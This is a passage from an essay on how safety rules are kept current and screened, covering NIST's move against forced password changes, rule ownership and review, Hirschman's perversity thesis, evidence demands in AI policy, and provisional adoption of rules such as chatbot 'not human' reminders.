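Forced password changes therefore gave much less protection than their supporters assumed, and they could also do harm. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, a set of answers from the US standards institute, warns of a "false sense of security" when an attacker can make the same alterations as the user. It also says that people have more reason to pick a weak password if they expect to use it only briefly. The evidence that forced changes achieve little is stronger than the evidence that they make accounts less safe overall, because the North Carolina study measured guessing and didn't count break-ins.

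NIST's 2017 edition recommended that organisations not require regular password changes. The 2025 edition, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, turns this recommendation into a prohibition. Organisations that follow it "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has obtained the password.

Hickford (2024) told NIST in a comment on the draft, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, that many security professionals still believed it recommended regular password changes, seven years after it had advised against them. Other standards and company policies often copy NIST's wording, so a correction has to reach them too.

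### Keeping guidance up to date

Every rule should have an owner, a named person or office with the power to change it. The owner keeps a record of why the rule exists and which other documents copy it. When the rule changes, the owner tells the people responsible for those documents. Such notice might have shortened the confusion over passwords.

The rule also needs a review date. A rule about ladders might last ten years without a review, but a list of tests for AI models could be out of date in six months. At each review, the owner looks at the evidence gathered since the last one and publishes a decision to keep, change or withdraw the rule. A rule that expires automatically would be riskier, because protection could lapse if the owner is too busy to review it.

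People who follow a rule are usually the first to see the harm it does, so they need a way to report it without going through the office that checks their compliance. Otherwise, an engineer who has to say "we broke the rule because it was dangerous" may say nothing. The rule's owner should publish how many reports arrive and what happened to them. A single well-investigated report can be enough to start a review, as reports of the early air bag deaths might have been.

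Adding a requirement should take as much evidence as removing one, because otherwise safety clutter builds up. If a plausible argument was enough to introduce a requirement, a better-supported argument against it should be enough to suspend it. Researchers can test removing a requirement the same way they test adding one, by randomly choosing which sites stop following it.

Applying equal standards still means considering the stakes. A fire door may be worth having even if there has never been a fire, so years without an accident are weak grounds for removing a rule against a rare catastrophe. The owner would need other evidence, such as a drill in which people escaped just as well without the door. The same caution applies to adding a rule that could itself cause a catastrophe.

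### The risk that screening delays protection

All this checking takes time, and opponents of a rule could use it to stop the rule altogether. The economist Albert Hirschman described a related tactic, which he called the perversity thesis, in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Over two centuries, opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for all and of the welfare state argued that each reform would achieve the opposite of its aim. This argument appeals to opponents because they can praise the aim while opposing every attempt to reach it. Hirschman also described two other arguments, that a reform will change nothing and that it will endanger something already won. He accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought people claimed this far more often than it happened.

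A demand for more evidence can have the same effect. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof would lead governments to neglect some dangers of AI. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. Companies also hold much of the evidence about their own AI systems, so a government that waits for proof may depend on the companies it wants to regulate to provide it.

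Even a good scientific standard can cause delay. The 2026 principles for AI trials set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. This means that if there were no real effect, a result at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 200 trials. The lottery result for federal inspections had a p-value of 0.07, far above that threshold. Regulators still have to decide whether to inspect workplaces, even while scientists leave the question open.

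Stock arguments are sometimes right, and we can tell which ones only from evidence. Peltzman's claim that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of car safety rules was a perversity argument, and later research on seat belts mostly failed to support it. A warning that forceful air bags would kill children would have sounded similar, but it would have been correct. Even so, keeping air bags out of cars until they were harmless would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

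Screening should therefore have a deadline, perhaps a few weeks for an ordinary rule. Anyone who claims the rule will backfire should have to explain how, who would suffer and what evidence would change their mind. If nobody can do this by the deadline, the rule goes ahead. Proposals to delay or repeal a rule should face the same questions, since leaving people unprotected can also do harm.

Where waiting is itself dangerous, a government can adopt a rule provisionally and measure its effect. Suppose the rule would prevent y incidents a month if it works and add x a month if it backfires, and let p be the chance that it backfires. Adopting it during the trial is better than waiting if

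p < y/(x + y).

If the rule would either prevent 10 incidents or cause 5 more, the government should adopt it unless the chance that it backfires is above two-thirds. If it could cause 40 more, the limit falls to 20%. This assumes that the government will withdraw a rule that fails, and that withdrawal undoes the harm. Withdrawing a rule that made companies publish details useful to attackers would not undo the harm, because nobody could make the details secret again.

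Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and allow independent assessments. These rules take staff time and need screening too, but they make later rules easier to judge.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human would suit provisional adoption well. A state could require them now and have companies randomly assign users different wordings and timings, with some users getting only a single notice at the start. Within months, researchers could compare the groups' wellbeing, looking separately at people in distress, and the state could withdraw any version that left them worse off.
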